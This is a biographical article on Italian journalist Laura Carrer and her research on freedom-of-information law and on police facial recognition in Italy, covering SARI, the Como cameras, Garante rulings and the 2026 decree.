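# Laura Carrer: Italian journalist and researcher on surveillance

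## Education and early work on whistleblowing and public records

Laura Carrer is an Italian journalist and researcher who writes about surveillance, especially how Italian police and city governments use facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to an identity. Her book *Black Box* (Carrer, 2023) describes systems then in use, including SARI, which the Italian police bought in 2017, and the cameras that the city of Como installed in 2020. In November 2025, she argued in a set of slides, *SARI Schedatura del Dipartimento di Pubblica Sicurezza e Riconoscimento Facciale* (Carrer, 2025), that secrecy leaves the police free to change how they use SARI. She came to the subject from freedom-of-information (FOI) law, which lets people ask a public body for documents or data.

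Carrer studied sociology and then took a master's in communication and media studies, according to an undated profile from the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights, an Italian digital-rights organisation. Her thesis was on how Italy's freedom of information law can help whistleblowers report corruption at work. The profile doesn't include her university, the dates of her studies or the thesis's argument. One possible link between the two subjects is that an employee who suspects a rigged contract may know that a revealing document exists but be unable to take it out of the office without being exposed. If any member of the public can request the document, someone else can obtain it without naming the employee.

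### The Italian FOI law

Italy has several rights of access to public records, which Pulizzi (2022), in *Tendenze e controtendenze in materia di accesso civico generalizzato*, traces back to law no. 241 of 1990. Under that law, applicants need a direct, concrete and current interest in a document, and they cannot ask for information that isn't already in one. Legislative decree no. 33 of 2013 added a right for anyone to demand material that a public body has a duty to publish. Legislative decree no. 97 of 2016 then added generalised civic access, the right that Italians usually mean by "FOIA". It lets anyone ask for data and documents that a public body holds beyond what it must publish, without having to show a legal interest.

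Campaigners helped shape the final text. Cesarano reported in *Italy Approves Its First Freedom of Information Act* that the government had corrected many of the faults that Foia4Italy, a network of 32 non-governmental organisations, had found in a draft from that January. One of these was administrative silence, which in effect let a public body refuse a request by never answering it.

To request documents or data from the police, an applicant fills in and signs a form and sends it with a copy of an identity document to the Department of Public Security, part of the Interior Ministry, or to the relevant local police office. According to the State Police guide *Accesso Civico*, applicants do not have to give reasons and pay only the cost of copying. The request must be specific enough for the office to identify the document or data, and the police treat generic requests as inadmissible. If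 someone asks for a manifestly unreasonable number of documents, the office may weigh the interest in access against the damage to its ordinary work.

Article 5 of the 2013 decree, as amended, gives the office thirty days to answer with a reasoned decision. If disclosure could harm a third party, such as a company that appears in the file, the office must first notify that party, which has ten days to object. The thirty-day period is suspended in the meantime.

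Article 5-bis allows an office to refuse a request if disclosure would do concrete harm to certain public interests: public security and public order, national security, defence, international relations, the state's economic stability, and criminal investigations and inspections. The office may also refuse in order to protect private interests, namely personal data, private correspondence and commercial interests such as trade secrets. Public security matters most to people who study the police, because almost any fact about a police tool can plausibly come under it. The applicant's main defence is the word "concrete", which requires the office to say what harm would follow as well as name the interest.

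After a refusal, or after thirty days without an answer, the applicant can ask for a review by the public body's officer for corruption prevention and transparency, who has twenty days to decide. The applicant can also go to the regional administrative court, with or without a review first, and then to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

Judges have not agreed on what the right is for. In judgment no. 10 of 2020, the Council of State's full bench told public bodies to consider the substance of what a citizen wants to know and avoid formalism. A year later, the regional court for Lombardy was stricter. A company that had won a public contract wanted to see the documents behind an arrangement inherited from another supplier, under which it believed it was being underpaid. The court held that a company without the legal position required by the 1990 law could not use generalised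 access as a "passepartout". Pulizzi criticises the ruling for treating access as a tool of the public interest when the decree grants it to the individual, and suspects that the underlying theory has served mainly to limit the number of requests. The theory probably threatens reporters less than companies with a financial grievance, since informing the public is easy to present as a public interest, but it still makes the outcome of an appeal harder to predict.

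### A request to the police, step by step

In 2024, StraLi, an Italian organisation that brings lawsuits to change the law, and the investigative outlet IrpiMedia used the procedure to request information about facial recognition. Giannini, the head of StraLi's digital rights team, describes the request in *Law Enforcement and Facial Recognition Technologies in Italy* (2024). The account does not mention Carrer, but she used the results of the request in her 2025 slides.

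StraLi had first sent informal, anonymous questionnaires to police headquarters, prosecutors and municipalities, without success. In May 2024 it and IrpiMedia filed formal requests with more than 15 regional and interregional offices of the forensic police. All of them forwarded the requests to the central forensic service, which refused some, saying that disclosure could concretely harm public order and safety. The applicants asked the Interior Ministry's transparency officer to review the refusals. They argued that the information would reveal nothing strategic about police premises, equipment, staff or operations, and that a public body owes more openness when it pays for a policing system with public money, including European funds. The officer agreed, and the ministry released the number of searches the forensic police had run in each of two years.

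The request could have failed at several points before that. Filing with 15 offices could have protected the applicants against one unhelpful official, but the requests were forwarded to a single office, which made the decision. The applicants then had to argue that information they had not seen was harmless, and their reviewer worked for the ministry whose police had refused them. The release was also limited. Even afterward, Giannini could not say whether officers use the system every day or get any special training in reading its results.

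In 2025, the director of the prison at Gjader, in Albania, refused a trade union's request for data on the same ground. Italy runs the prison under an agreement with the Albanian government. The union's secretary applied for a review on 11 March, and the transparency officer at the justice ministry upheld the refusal on 31 March, after which the union could only go to court. The Ministero della Giustizia (2025) explained in a reply to a parliamentary question that both decisions were based on security, national defence and international relations.

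### Whistleblowers and reporters at Transparency International Italia

Carrer worked on both subjects of her thesis at the Italian chapter of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation. According to her Hermes Center profile, part of her job was to assist whistleblowers who used ALAC, the chapter's *Allerta Anticorruzione* service, an online platform where people can anonymously report corruption and other wrongdoing. The profile includes no case numbers or examples, so the scale of this work is unknown.

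The other part was FOIA4journalists, a project to help reporters use the 2016 law. Carrer was in charge of it by 30 November 2018, when her slides for the E-privacy conference in Rome, *FOIA e giornalismo* (Carrer, 2018), gave her title as *responsabile*, or head. She and Davide Del Monte, then the chapter's executive director, answered the journalists who wrote in. They offered to file requests together with reporters and to take up requests that had already failed. The slides don't say how many requests there were either.

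In one case, a reporter investigating illegal cross-border waste traffic asked a public body for the export notifications of a company that shipped waste out of the port of Taranto, in southern Italy. The law treats such a company as a third party with interests to defend, so the public body notified it and passed on the reporter's full details, including home city and telephone number. The company's owner, whom the reporter suspected of trafficking and of links to dangerous people, phoned to ask about the request and tried to intimidate the reporter. The public body eventually released the documents.

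For a second request in the same investigation, the reporter took legal advice and asked the public body to black out the home address, telephone number and e-mail address on it. The officials did so in the copy they sent to the company, but they copied the reporter on the covering message, which showed the company the reporter's name and certified e-mail address. This was the second time the company had learned that someone was investigating it. When Carrer gave the talk, the request was still open, although every legal deadline had passed.

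The slides don't name the company, the reporter or the public body, so outsiders cannot check this account. The mechanism is still plausible because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The applicant has to give a name, the public body has to notify the third party, and, on Carrer's reading, no provision covers an applicant who has reason to fear that third party. She argued that the European data protection rules that took effect in 2018 did not help because the Italian decree adapting national law to them referred back to the existing access laws.

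Carrer advised reporters to ask in the request itself for personal data to be removed or masked, citing the right to inform the public and a concrete fear for their physical safety. The law's main appeal is that applicants don't have to explain their requests, so a reporter who follows this advice gives up some of that freedom for a better chance of protection. Carrer also wanted a journalist to take the matter to a regional court or to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Although Italian courts are not bound by precedent as English courts are, she thought a favourable decision would force lawmakers to deal with the problem.

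She then turned to European institutions, where she saw an asymmetry. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had refused to release the slides and list of participants from a conference on virtual currencies, partly to protect attendees' personal information. The European Commission, meanwhile, distrusted requests filed through the website AskTheEU, because applicants need give only an e-mail address and can invent an identity. It suspected one applicant of filing some 57 appeals under 13 names in 2012 and 2013. The Commission's concern is fair, but it makes the reporter's problem harder to solve, because the obvious way to protect an applicant at risk is to allow anonymous requests.

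### The Hermes Center and Carrer's titles there

The next organisation in Carrer's career, the Hermes Center, grew up around GlobaLeaks, the software behind ALAC. GlobaLeaks is a free program for running anonymous reporting sites, which its developers began in December 2010. It uses the Tor network to hide where users are connecting from, encrypts each report so that only chosen recipients can open it, and deletes reports after a set period. An editor's note to ComplexDiscovery's *A Chilling Ciao?* also lists transparency, accountability and freedom of speech online among the organisation's concerns. The Hermes Center belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil and human rights groups from across Europe.

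Carrer's position at Hermes is less clear than her position at Transparency International Italia. The Hermes Center's only title for her is "Fellow, Digital Rights Unit", in the same undated profile. The profile describes her work for Transparency International in the present tense, so the two roles must have overlapped, which would date the profile to around 2018. It gives no start or end date for the fellowship.

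She was still contributing to Hermes's work in May 2024. *I rischi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Di Salvo, 2024), a policy paper for Hermes and The Good Lobby Italia on applying the European Union's AI Act, lists her as a contributor, without a title. It also lists Del Monte and Claudio Agosti, one of the first developers of GlobaLeaks. "Researcher" fairly describes her work for Hermes, but no dated document supports it as a formal title. No dated document supports "head" of FOI work there either. Her dated post of that kind was at FOIA4journalists, a Transparency International project.

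### Live and retrospective facial recognition

Carrer's work on digital rights led her to biometric surveillance, the monitoring of people through measurable bodily features such as the face. Facial recognition software locates points on a face, for example the eyes, nose and chin, and compares them with the same points on other faces. The police can use it in two ways.

Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to search a database for a face from a stored image, such as a security camera still. According to Carrer, the Italian police's system returns a list of photographs and names in order of similarity, each with a percentage, and an officer then confirms the match by hand.

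Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera, including people nobody is looking for, and compares each face with a list of wanted persons in real time. In *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali objected to this, among other things, in the live system that the Interior Ministry wanted to use. The authority found that the system had no legal basis and, as designed, would amount to indiscriminate or mass surveillance.

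A retrospective search of stored photographs is less sweeping than live recognition, but it is harder for outsiders to notice because it takes place on a police computer, whereas live recognition needs cameras in a public place. According to Giannini, before the 2024 release the public heard of such searches only when newspapers reported that one had led to a suspect.

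## Research at the Hermes Center on police and border facial recognition

Carrer's first documented work on facial recognition was an investigation of cameras in Como, a city in northern Italy, which she and two colleagues published in June 2020. They began by requesting the city's records through FOIA4journalists, a project Carrer was running at the time. By April 2021 she was writing for the Hermes Center's campaign against biometric surveillance in public places. She does not explain the change of subject in any known interview, so her motive can only be inferred. It seems likely that the reason was practical, since a city that buys cameras produces tenders, risk assessments and e-mails, and she already knew how to obtain such documents from Italian offices.

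### The Como cameras

The fullest account of the case is Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*, which Carrer co-wrote. In September 2018 the Chinese company Huawei approached the city to show its "smart city" products. The city held a tender, and the only bidder, A2A Smart City, part of an Italian energy group, won. A2A installed Huawei technology, including six cameras that covered a park near the railway station. Besides capturing faces, the system could detect loitering and unattended packages, search for people on a "blacklist" and avoid recording people on a "red list" of VIPs.

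In 2016, hundreds of migrants were stuck in the same park because they could not cross the Swiss border, four kilometres away. The crisis ended within three months, but the city's documents still referred to it, and the head of the municipal police wrote that it had spread a sense of insecurity. When the reporters asked the local chief of the state police about crime there, the chief replied that the province was among the safest in the country and that the area around the station had no specific crime problem. This reply undercuts the city's case for the cameras.

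The files also included the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation examines the risks of handling personal data. The city produced it after awarding the contract, left out the system's more intrusive functions and did not consider how accurately the software recognised faces. In an e-mail of 17 January 2019, A2A told the city that it was contacting the Garante. The reporters concluded from the Garante's later decision that the company had never done so, and that their own request for information had started the authority's investigation. They have an interest in that conclusion, but they put the documents they had obtained online, so readers can check much of the story.

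On 26 February 2020 the Garante found the processing unlawful and ordered Como to suspend the system. *Facial Recognition*, a commentary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, explains that this was because a city could not use such a system for policing unless a national law authorised it and set limits and conditions.

A2A had won a second tender in January 2020, worth €261,777 a year, and in May, after the order, the city installed more cameras with facial recognition in other areas. The city said it was keeping them switched off for future use. Reclaim Your Face's *Week of actions* dates the earlier system, in the park, to 2019. In August 2020 local newspapers reported that the cameras had failed the city's own test and did not recognise faces, which the city blamed on a software update. These reports are the only evidence about errors in the case, and they are second-hand and give no test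 dates or conditions.

Carrer wrote the Privacy International article with Riccardo Coluccini, a freelance journalist and then vice-president of the Hermes Center, and Philip Di Salvo, a researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana. In it, they call the June 2020 article in the Italian edition of *Wired* "our Wired investigation", and Reclaim Your Face also credits the investigation to the three of them. Neither source specifies who did which part. The Privacy International article lists Carrer as head of FOIA4journalists and a Hermes Center fellow. It covers events of August 2020, so she still held both posts then or later, and the undated Hermes profile could be more recent than 2018.

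### How SARI searches for a face

The police system was already in use when Como bought its cameras. The Interior Ministry set out what it wanted in a 2016 tender specification, Ministero dell'Interno's *Capitolato tecnico*. Parsec 3.26, a company from Lecce, supplied the system in 2017, according to IrpiMedia's *Lo scontro Viminale-Garante della privacy sul riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale*, an investigation from January 2021. Before SARI, forensic police officers could search their photograph records only by text, such as a person's name, sex or eye colour. SARI Enterprise lets them search with a picture. The specification describes the process as follows:

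1. An operator uploads an image. If it contains several faces, the operator chooses one.
2. The software locates the face, adjusts contrast and noise, and corrects for lighting and pose.
3. It turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features.
4. It compares this template with templates from the stored photographs and ranks the results by similarity.
5. It groups photographs of the same person under one identification code and shows the best match from each group. The operator can then open a candidate's record beside the original image.

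The ministry wanted results within 15 seconds from a database of 10 million images. Operators could narrow a search by details such as sex, height or "race". The system was to start with two databases, one of people the police had photographed and one of unidentified people linked to crimes. Administrators could connect more databases from a settings panel, without changing the program. This design lends some support to Carrer's later argument about secrecy, because the police could widen a search without making a purchase that outsiders might notice.

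The operator's check is the main safeguard against a wrong match, but it is weaker than it sounds. The software looks for the faces most like the one in the image, so an innocent person near the top of the list will probably resemble the suspect to the operator too. Unless the police set a minimum score, the software will list someone even when the suspect isn't in the database. A tender doesn't show how carefully officers compare the faces.

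The same is true of the error rate. The ministry required a main algorithm that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested in 2013, and it told bidders that the photographs in its own database varied in quality. A laboratory test doesn't show how often an algorithm would falsely match a blurred camera still to one of those photographs. The ministry also asked for activity logs, so it should have been able to count searches from the beginning. Counting mistakes is harder, because someone has to record afterwards whether each match was right. Early news reports don't provide these figures. ZDNet's *Face recognition* mentions arrests of shoplifters and burglars soon after an eight-month test, but successful arrests are the cases newspapers are most likely to report.

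SARI Real-Time, the live part of the system, was to use the same main algorithm and alert officers within two seconds when a face matched one on its watch-list. The ministry specified ten cameras, up to six faces per frame and portable equipment for use at events and demonstrations. In the opening pages of the tender, the ministry put the watch-list at hundreds of thousands of people, but the hardware requirements gave 10,000 images. The Garante later used the figure of 10,000.

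### Who is in AFIS

SARI Enterprise regularly copies new photographs from AFIS. According to Carrer, AFIS includes people photographed for offences in Italy, people under investigation, irregular migrants, asylum seekers and anyone who renews a residence permit. A foreigner with no criminal record can therefore appear in a list of possible matches, while an Italian with no record normally cannot.

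Carrer's 2025 slides give a total of 18,460,372 photographic records for 2022. Of these, 13,516,259 were of people from outside Europe, 1,654,917 of other Europeans and 3,289,196 (about 18%) of Italians. The police added another 992,093 records in 2023. The totals are for records rather than people, since the police may photograph the same person several times.

Other journalists had reported the imbalance first. L'Indipendente's *Ingannare il riconoscimento facciale* (2021) credits a 2019 investigation by Angius and Coluccini with finding more than 16 million records and more than 9 million profiles, mostly of foreigners. ZDNet also reported 16 million photographs, but said that nine million of them belonged to people whom the police had identified only once. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the remaining seven million photographs would have to belong to very few people.

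On 26 July 2018 the Garante cleared SARI Enterprise. Gilardi and Vaciago explain in *Videosorveglianza biometrica degli enti pubblici* that the Garante decided the system was not a new kind of processing. The police already had legal authority to search these photographs by hand, and the software only made the search faster, provided that an operator checked the results. Como had no such authority, so the Garante could reach the opposite conclusion there less than two years later.

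Gilardi and Vaciago, both of the legal technology company LT42, find the reasoning persuasive as long as SARI automates what officers did before. That condition is doubtful, because an officer who had only a stranger's face from a security camera had no name to type and could not have compared the face with millions of photographs by eye. Software that makes this comparison in 15 seconds allows searches that nobody would have attempted by hand. The 2018 decision also did not cover SARI Real-Time, which the Garante was investigating separately.

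### The plan for the ports and the Garante's opinion

While that investigation was open, the ministry set out to upgrade SARI. In tender papers IrpiMedia examined, the ministry described SARI Real-Time as a "tactical system" for monitoring migrants' landings, filming related illegal activity and identifying those involved. It also wanted SARI Enterprise to help check photographs in identity documents. Documents IrpiMedia obtained through an FOI request showed that the ministry had not answered the Garante's questions.

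The budget was €246,000, partly from the European Union's Internal Security Fund. The Hermes Center wrote in Reclaim Your Face's *Face recognition at Italian borders shows why we need a ban* that the money would pay for software that could handle at least two cameras and a watch-list of up to 10,000 people. The equipment had to fit in a backpack so officers could set it up in hard-to-reach places. None of this reporting was Carrer's. Statewatch's *Italy* credits the IrpiMedia investigation to Coluccini, and the Hermes article has no personal byline.

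The police wanted the system because a landing brings many people ashore at once, and officers looking for a known suspect have little time. It was also meant to help with public order and particular criminal investigations. The ministry told the Garante that the system would delete images immediately.

In its opinion of 16 April 2021, the Garante answered that deletion did not solve the problem. To find one person on the watch-list, the software would first have to create a biometric template for everyone in view, including at political and social events. The authority concluded that surveillance targeted at a few individuals could become surveillance of everyone. It said an adequate law would have to define when the police could use such a system, who could be put on the watch-list and what would happen after a false match. The law would also have to address how well the system works for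 people from ethnic minorities.

Parliament could pass the missing law, so the opinion was not a permanent ban. The Camera dei deputati (2026) received evidence on a draft decree that covers real-time identification for preventive purposes. Carrer dated the Garante's decision to 2022 in her 2025 slides, but the authority announced it in 2021.

The Garante described SARI Real-Time as not yet active, and the police said they had never used it. According to the introduction to the Hermes article, however, police "are deploying" biometric systems against people at the border. The tender supports the weaker claim that the ministry was preparing to deploy them.

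### Carrer and the Reclaim Your Face campaign

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of European civil society groups that wants a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Hermes Center led its Italian campaign and asked the Interior Ministry to publish its evaluations of SARI's algorithms, the number of searches, and data on the faces in the database. It wanted a ban in public spaces with no exceptions for the police.

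Carrer's documented contribution is an April 2021 article on the Garante's opinion, written with Coluccini. The byline gives her role as "research & advocacy", the closest to a formal research title at Hermes that she has in a datable document. In *Italy wins*, Carrer and Coluccini trace the Garante's investigation to a 2017 news article and say that the Hermes Center pressed the authority to finish it. The pressure may have helped, but its effect cannot be measured because the Garante's announcement gives only legal reasons.

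They also supported, with reservations, a bill from the member of parliament Filippo Sensi to suspend facial recognition in public spaces until the end of 2021. The Hermes Center thought the suspension was too short and wanted the bill to cover all biometric surveillance. On 17 April, representatives of the center appeared on a television programme with Sensi and a board member of the Garante. They received an assurance that 287 municipalities with ministry funding for new cameras would not be able to use biometric technology. The assurance was not binding, and Como had shown that a city could install such cameras first and wait for the law to change.

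Italy later adopted a moratorium, but it restricted the police less than the campaign had hoped. EDRi's *Italy introduces a moratorium on video surveillance systems that use facial recognition* explains that the police could still use such systems if the Garante approved each case, and that courts and prosecutors needed no prior approval. The moratorium covered only video surveillance, so it did not apply to facial recognition services such as Clearview AI. It was first due to expire in December 2023. By May 2024 the expiry date was the end of 2025, according to L'Indipendente's *Roma* (2024), an article about Rome's plan for facial recognition in metro stations.

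In May 2022 campaigners collected signatures in Italian cities for a Europe-wide ban and took European Greens representatives and Czech journalists to the park in Como. The cameras were still there, with facial recognition turned off. Coluccini and Del Monte spoke for the Hermes Center at a related event. The campaign's account mentions Carrer only in connection with the Como investigation.

Carrer also gave a two-hour online guest lecture on social media moderation and disinformation to a University of Padua class on 21 May 2021. The announcement, Università di Padova's *Architettura dei social media* (2021), lists her under the Hermes Center, so she was still affiliated with it that spring.

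### The Hermes Center's border study

The Hermes Center covered the ports again in a longer study of how Italian authorities identify migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, and what happens to their fingerprints and facial images. EDRi's summary, *Technologies for border surveillance and control in Italy* (2022), attributes the study to the center and names no individual author. Carrer had a research role there ten months earlier and may have contributed, but the summary gives no evidence that she did.

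The study's main finding is that people arriving in Italy know little about where the authorities will keep their biometric data or how they will use it, and are in no position to refuse. The center describes this as a kind of barter, in which people give up their data in exchange for reception and the information they need to continue their journey. The summary doesn't describe the interviews or documents behind this finding, so it is hard to judge how widely it applies. It is easier to check the account of the ports, in which the ministry bought SARI Real-Time for protests and public events, then planned to use it on people arriving by boat, and dropped it after the Garante's decision. The tender papers and the opinion support the account of the purchase and the planned use, and the reason given for dropping the system.

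The center objects that AFIS keeps records of people who have committed robbery or murder in the same database as those of asylum seekers and people with valid residence permits. It argues that everyone in the database automatically becomes a suspect whenever the police run a search. This overstates the legal position, and operators can limit a search to part of the database. But an unrestricted search compares the suspect's face with photographs of asylum seekers, who have no obvious way of finding out.

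The center recommended keeping biometric data on vulnerable groups separate from criminal records. It wanted the Interior Ministry to explain how long AFIS keeps data, let the Garante examine how the police enter data into it, and allow public, independent tests of SARI's performance every six months. It also asked organisations working at the landing sites to train their staff in data protection and informed consent, since they often overlook both under pressure to provide legal and psychological help. Of these proposals, the six-monthly tests would do most to show how often SARI identifies the wrong person, which is not clear from the tenders.

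## Journalism, the book Black Box and the police search figures

Carrer's known dated news articles appeared in only two outlets. The Italian edition of *Wired* published the Como investigation in June 2020, and IrpiMedia published an article about prosecutions of activists on 21 July 2025. She wrote both with colleagues. She has also written articles for two advocacy organisations, Privacy International and Reclaim Your Face. The list is probably incomplete, since five years separate the two news articles, but her Hermes Center profile doesn't name any publication that could fill the gap.

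The July 2025 article is also her earliest known byline at IrpiMedia. *17° Convegno Annuale del Centro Nexa* (Bergantino, 2025), an invitation to a conference in Turin on 15 December 2025, lists her as "Giornalista, IrpiMedia". Neither document shows when she started working with the outlet or whether she is on staff.

### *Black Box*

The Italian publisher Ledizioni released Carrer's 173-page book in July 2023, between the two articles, in a series called Il Quant. The publisher's page for the book has no reviews, and there is no known interview in which Carrer explains her argument, so what follows comes from the publisher's summary.

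The summary opens with the question of what happens when a video surveillance system can pick out a face and attach an identity and a score to it, with no real human supervision. The publisher describes such systems as imperfect and inevitably subject to bias, though they seem neutral and more precise than people. The lack of human supervision doesn't quite describe SARI, in which an officer has to confirm each match.

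The summary doesn't explain what kind of bias Carrer means. An algorithm may make more mistakes with some groups than with others, which a laboratory can measure and a developer can reduce. A database may also contain far more photographs of some groups, so even an algorithm that is equally accurate for every group would wrongly list more of their members. "Inevitably" is too strong for an algorithm's errors, but easier to defend for a police database in which most of the photographs are of foreigners.

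On urban security, the publisher cites the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of "disciplinary power", in which people who know they may be watched start to police themselves. On this view, security policies give an existing form of control new tools. The Como files support part of the argument, because the city cited a sense of insecurity in a place where the local police chief saw no specific crime problem. The files don't show whether the cameras changed how anyone behaved in the park.

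The publisher also calls Como's system the first of its kind in Italy, which is doubtful. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium*, writes that a police system at the stadium started in August 2016. Como may have been the first city government to install one.

### Three prosecutions and their wiretaps

*The government wants to criminalise social struggles* (Bagnoli and Carrer, 2025) uses the court files of three prosecutions to examine how investigators monitored activists and sea rescuers. The methods included wiretaps, hidden microphones and spyware, which gives an investigator access to a phone's messages and control of its camera and microphone. Italian law once reserved such methods for a narrow range of crimes. In all three cases, the main charges that had justified the surveillance failed.

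The largest case began in 2016, when prosecutors in Trapani, Sicily, investigated Save the Children, Médecins Sans Frontières and Jugend Rettet, the operator of the rescue ship *Iuventa*, for aiding illegal immigration. Investigators put undercover agents on ships, infected activists' phones with spyware and hid microphones on the *Iuventa*'s bridge, where phones had no signal. They also listened in on lawyers and reporters. A judge dismissed the charges against the *Iuventa*'s crew in April 2024.

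In Milan, prosecutors treated nine members of a housing committee in the Giambellino district as a criminal association for occupying empty public housing. A judge allowed the prosecutors to tap 40 phone numbers between October 2016 and April 2017, although the Carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces, had already identified the members. The members lost at trial, but in December 2024 the appeal court threw out the main charges and convicted them only of resisting arrest and other minor offences.

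The Turin case, known as Scintilla, supports the article's argument less well, because the police had a serious crime to investigate, even if the charge they chose was wrong. The case began with about twenty explosive packages addressed to targets including companies involved in running migrant detention centres. Courts twice acquitted all 18 anarchists of subversive association, but the appeal court sentenced three of them for offences including possessing explosives and conspiring to set fire to a detention centre.

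Bagnoli and Carrer connect the cases to the security law that Parliament approved in June 2025. The law created offences that match the activities in the files, such as occupying someone's home and rioting in a migrant detention centre, and it always allows wiretaps when prosecutors allege illegal occupation. If prosecutors no longer need a conspiracy charge to get a wiretap, a later acquittal on conspiracy will do less to expose weak grounds for surveillance.

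In the article, Franco Roberti, Italy's national anti-mafia prosecutor from 2013 to 2017, defended wiretapping as the primary tool of criminal investigation "because it is objective", and pointed to thirty years of convictions. He added that a judge must authorise each wiretap, and that whether the judge assesses the evidence correctly depends on the case. He thought wiretapping had also worked against terrorism, though to a lesser extent. The convictions are good evidence that wiretaps can prove mafia crimes, but they don't show how many people investigators listened to without finding anything.

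The three chosen cases show that judges in three different cities have approved very intrusive surveillance on charges that later collapsed. They can't show how often this happens. That would require examining every investigation in which a judge approved wiretaps on similar charges, including those that ended in conviction. An acquittal also doesn't prove that the authorisation was wrong, since the judge has to assess a suspicion before the evidence is complete.

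The article's boldest claim, that the real goal was to map activist groups, has weaker support. Bagnoli and Carrer attribute it partly to some of the judges, but they directly quote only defence lawyers on motive. The appeal judges they quote on Giambellino say only that the occupations were very different from a criminal conspiracy. The credits also list Bagnoli as both co-author and fact-checker, although another journalist edited the piece.

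### Counting SARI searches

A SARI search may leave much less of a record than a wiretap, whose authorisation reporters can look for in the court file years later. According to Giannini, prosecutors can in theory use the results of a search only to steer an investigation, not as evidence at trial. The number of searches is therefore one of the few available measures of how the police use SARI.

The first figures came from the FOI requests that StraLi and IrpiMedia filed in May 2024. IrpiMedia's *Il Viminale ci tiene all’oscuro su come e quanto usa il sistema* (2024), by Riccardo Coluccini, Giannini and Lorenzo Sottile, first reported them on 24 July. Carrer did not co-write it. In her 2025 slides, she attributes the figures to a "legal battle", but Giannini describes only the ministry's internal review, and in October 2024 there was still no Italian case law on SARI.

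| Year | SARI Enterprise searches | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 79,362 | – |
| 2023 | 131,023 | 51,661 (65%) |
| 2024 | 181,705 | 50,682 (39%) |

The 2024 figure appears in Carrer's slides. A request from May 2024 could not have produced a total for the whole year, so the figure must come from a later release, which she doesn't identify. Searches rose by about 51,000 in each year, so growth slowed only in percentage terms. By 2024 the police were running nearly 500 searches a day. This partly answers Giannini's question about whether SARI is a daily tool. The police as a whole use it every day, though a few busy offices could account for most of the use.

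Carrer compares the 65% rise in searches with a 5.5% fall in crime. The crime figure compares the first seven months of 2023 with the same months of 2022, while the search figures cover full years, but this mismatch is too small to explain the difference. Still, searches can rise without more crime if more cameras supply images, more officers have access, or officers run several searches in one case. IrpiMedia found that Italy had far more searches per thousand crimes than other European countries, but also called the data too incomplete for a public debate.

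The totals don't show errors or misuse. A search that found a murderer counts the same as one that led officers to an innocent person, or one that an officer made out of curiosity. Readers could tell these apart only if the ministry published the reason for each search, the result of the operator's check and what happened to the suspect afterwards.

The totals do not show how individual searches were used. In one case Giannini describes, a prosecutor in Milan used SARI to compare footage of a brawl with faces found through phone accounts, presumably WhatsApp profile pictures. The prosecutor cited the match in a request to hold a suspect before trial, although such results are meant only to guide investigators. The comparison also went beyond the use the Garante had cleared in 2018, which was searching police photographs.

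Polizia Moderna, the State Police magazine, puts the AFIS database at 20 million *fotosegnalamenti*, meaning occasions on which the police photographed and registered someone. This is consistent with Carrer's total once the 2023 additions are included. People from outside Europe account for 73% of the 2022 records, but someone who renews a residence permit several times may have several records, so the figure is a share of records, not of people. It describes the photographs SARI searches for a suspect and does not show who commits crimes.

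### Carrer's case for disclosure

Carrer probably prepared her slides for the December conference, since the latest event in them dates from November 2025. The Nexa Center for Internet and Society held the conference, on opacity, police files and power in the digital age, at the Politecnico di Torino. In the slides she argues that the public needs to know how SARI works because its present uses set the boundaries for future systems. She warns that if the public does not know, the police can change their procedures unnoticed, and retrospective recognition can turn into live recognition.

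She compares Italy with Britain, where public bodies disclose more:

- In August 2025 the British data protection regulator published an audit of the South Wales and Gwent police. It found that their impact assessments were appropriate and gave a high level of assurance that they were complying with data protection law.
- In November 2025 the immigration enforcement service published its impact assessment for a trial of live recognition at ports, aimed at people returning in breach of a deportation order.
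- Essex Police publish their assessments and results for live recognition, including the number of suspects found.

These examples show that a police force can release such documents and continue to operate, which weakens the Italian ministry's claim that disclosure would harm public security. They also show that disclosure doesn't stop a system from growing. Two of the three examples concern live recognition, and the port trial resembles the use of SARI Real-Time that the Garante blocked in 2021. A campaigner who wants a ban, as the Hermes Center does, might prefer Italy's restrictions to Britain's transparency.

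The warning about live use is technically plausible. Garante Privacy (2021) noted that SARI Real-Time could also record what its cameras filmed, so the same equipment could raise live alerts and supply images for later searches. Retrospective use has already widened too. According to Polizia Moderna, AIM4SIE can turn a freehand drawing into a realistic face. After a witness has corrected the face, officers can search for it with SARI, which will rank the nearest matches even though the image is not a photograph of anyone. The police did not hide this change, since they described it in their own magazine.

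In 2016 the Garante approved a system at Rome's Olympic Stadium that could compare footage of clashes with pictures taken at the entrances. From 2021 a new system, when switched on, took seven photographs of each person entering and kept them for seven days with the ticket data. Rijtano could not establish whether it created biometric templates of everyone on entry, although an anonymous source said it may have. A 2021 document called the system "real-time", but the company managing the stadium denied this.

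The Interior Ministry refused to disclose how often it had used the system to identify someone, citing harm to public security. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the Garante wrote that the system lacked an adequate legal basis, and the ministry suspended it the next day. The system was not SARI, and the evidence on whether it worked live is contradictory. But the same ministry had run it for four years without a sufficient legal basis while withholding the information outsiders needed to judge it.

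### The 2026 decree on police use of AI

Nine months after the Turin conference, Italy adopted a law that allows live recognition. Legislative decree no. 160 of 9 September 2026 appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 September, and its rules took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree adapts Italian law to the EU's AI Act, which bans most live recognition by police in public places but lets member states authorise certain exceptions.

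*Facial recognition* (Cimmarusti, 2026), an article in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, describes Article 8 as the government approved it on 4 August. The police may use live facial recognition to prevent specific threats and to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. A senior police commander requests authorisation and a public prosecutor decides. The authorisation must specify the area and the people sought. It lasts up to fifteen days and can be extended by fifteen days at a time. The police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose, so they can't connect the cameras to all of AFIS.

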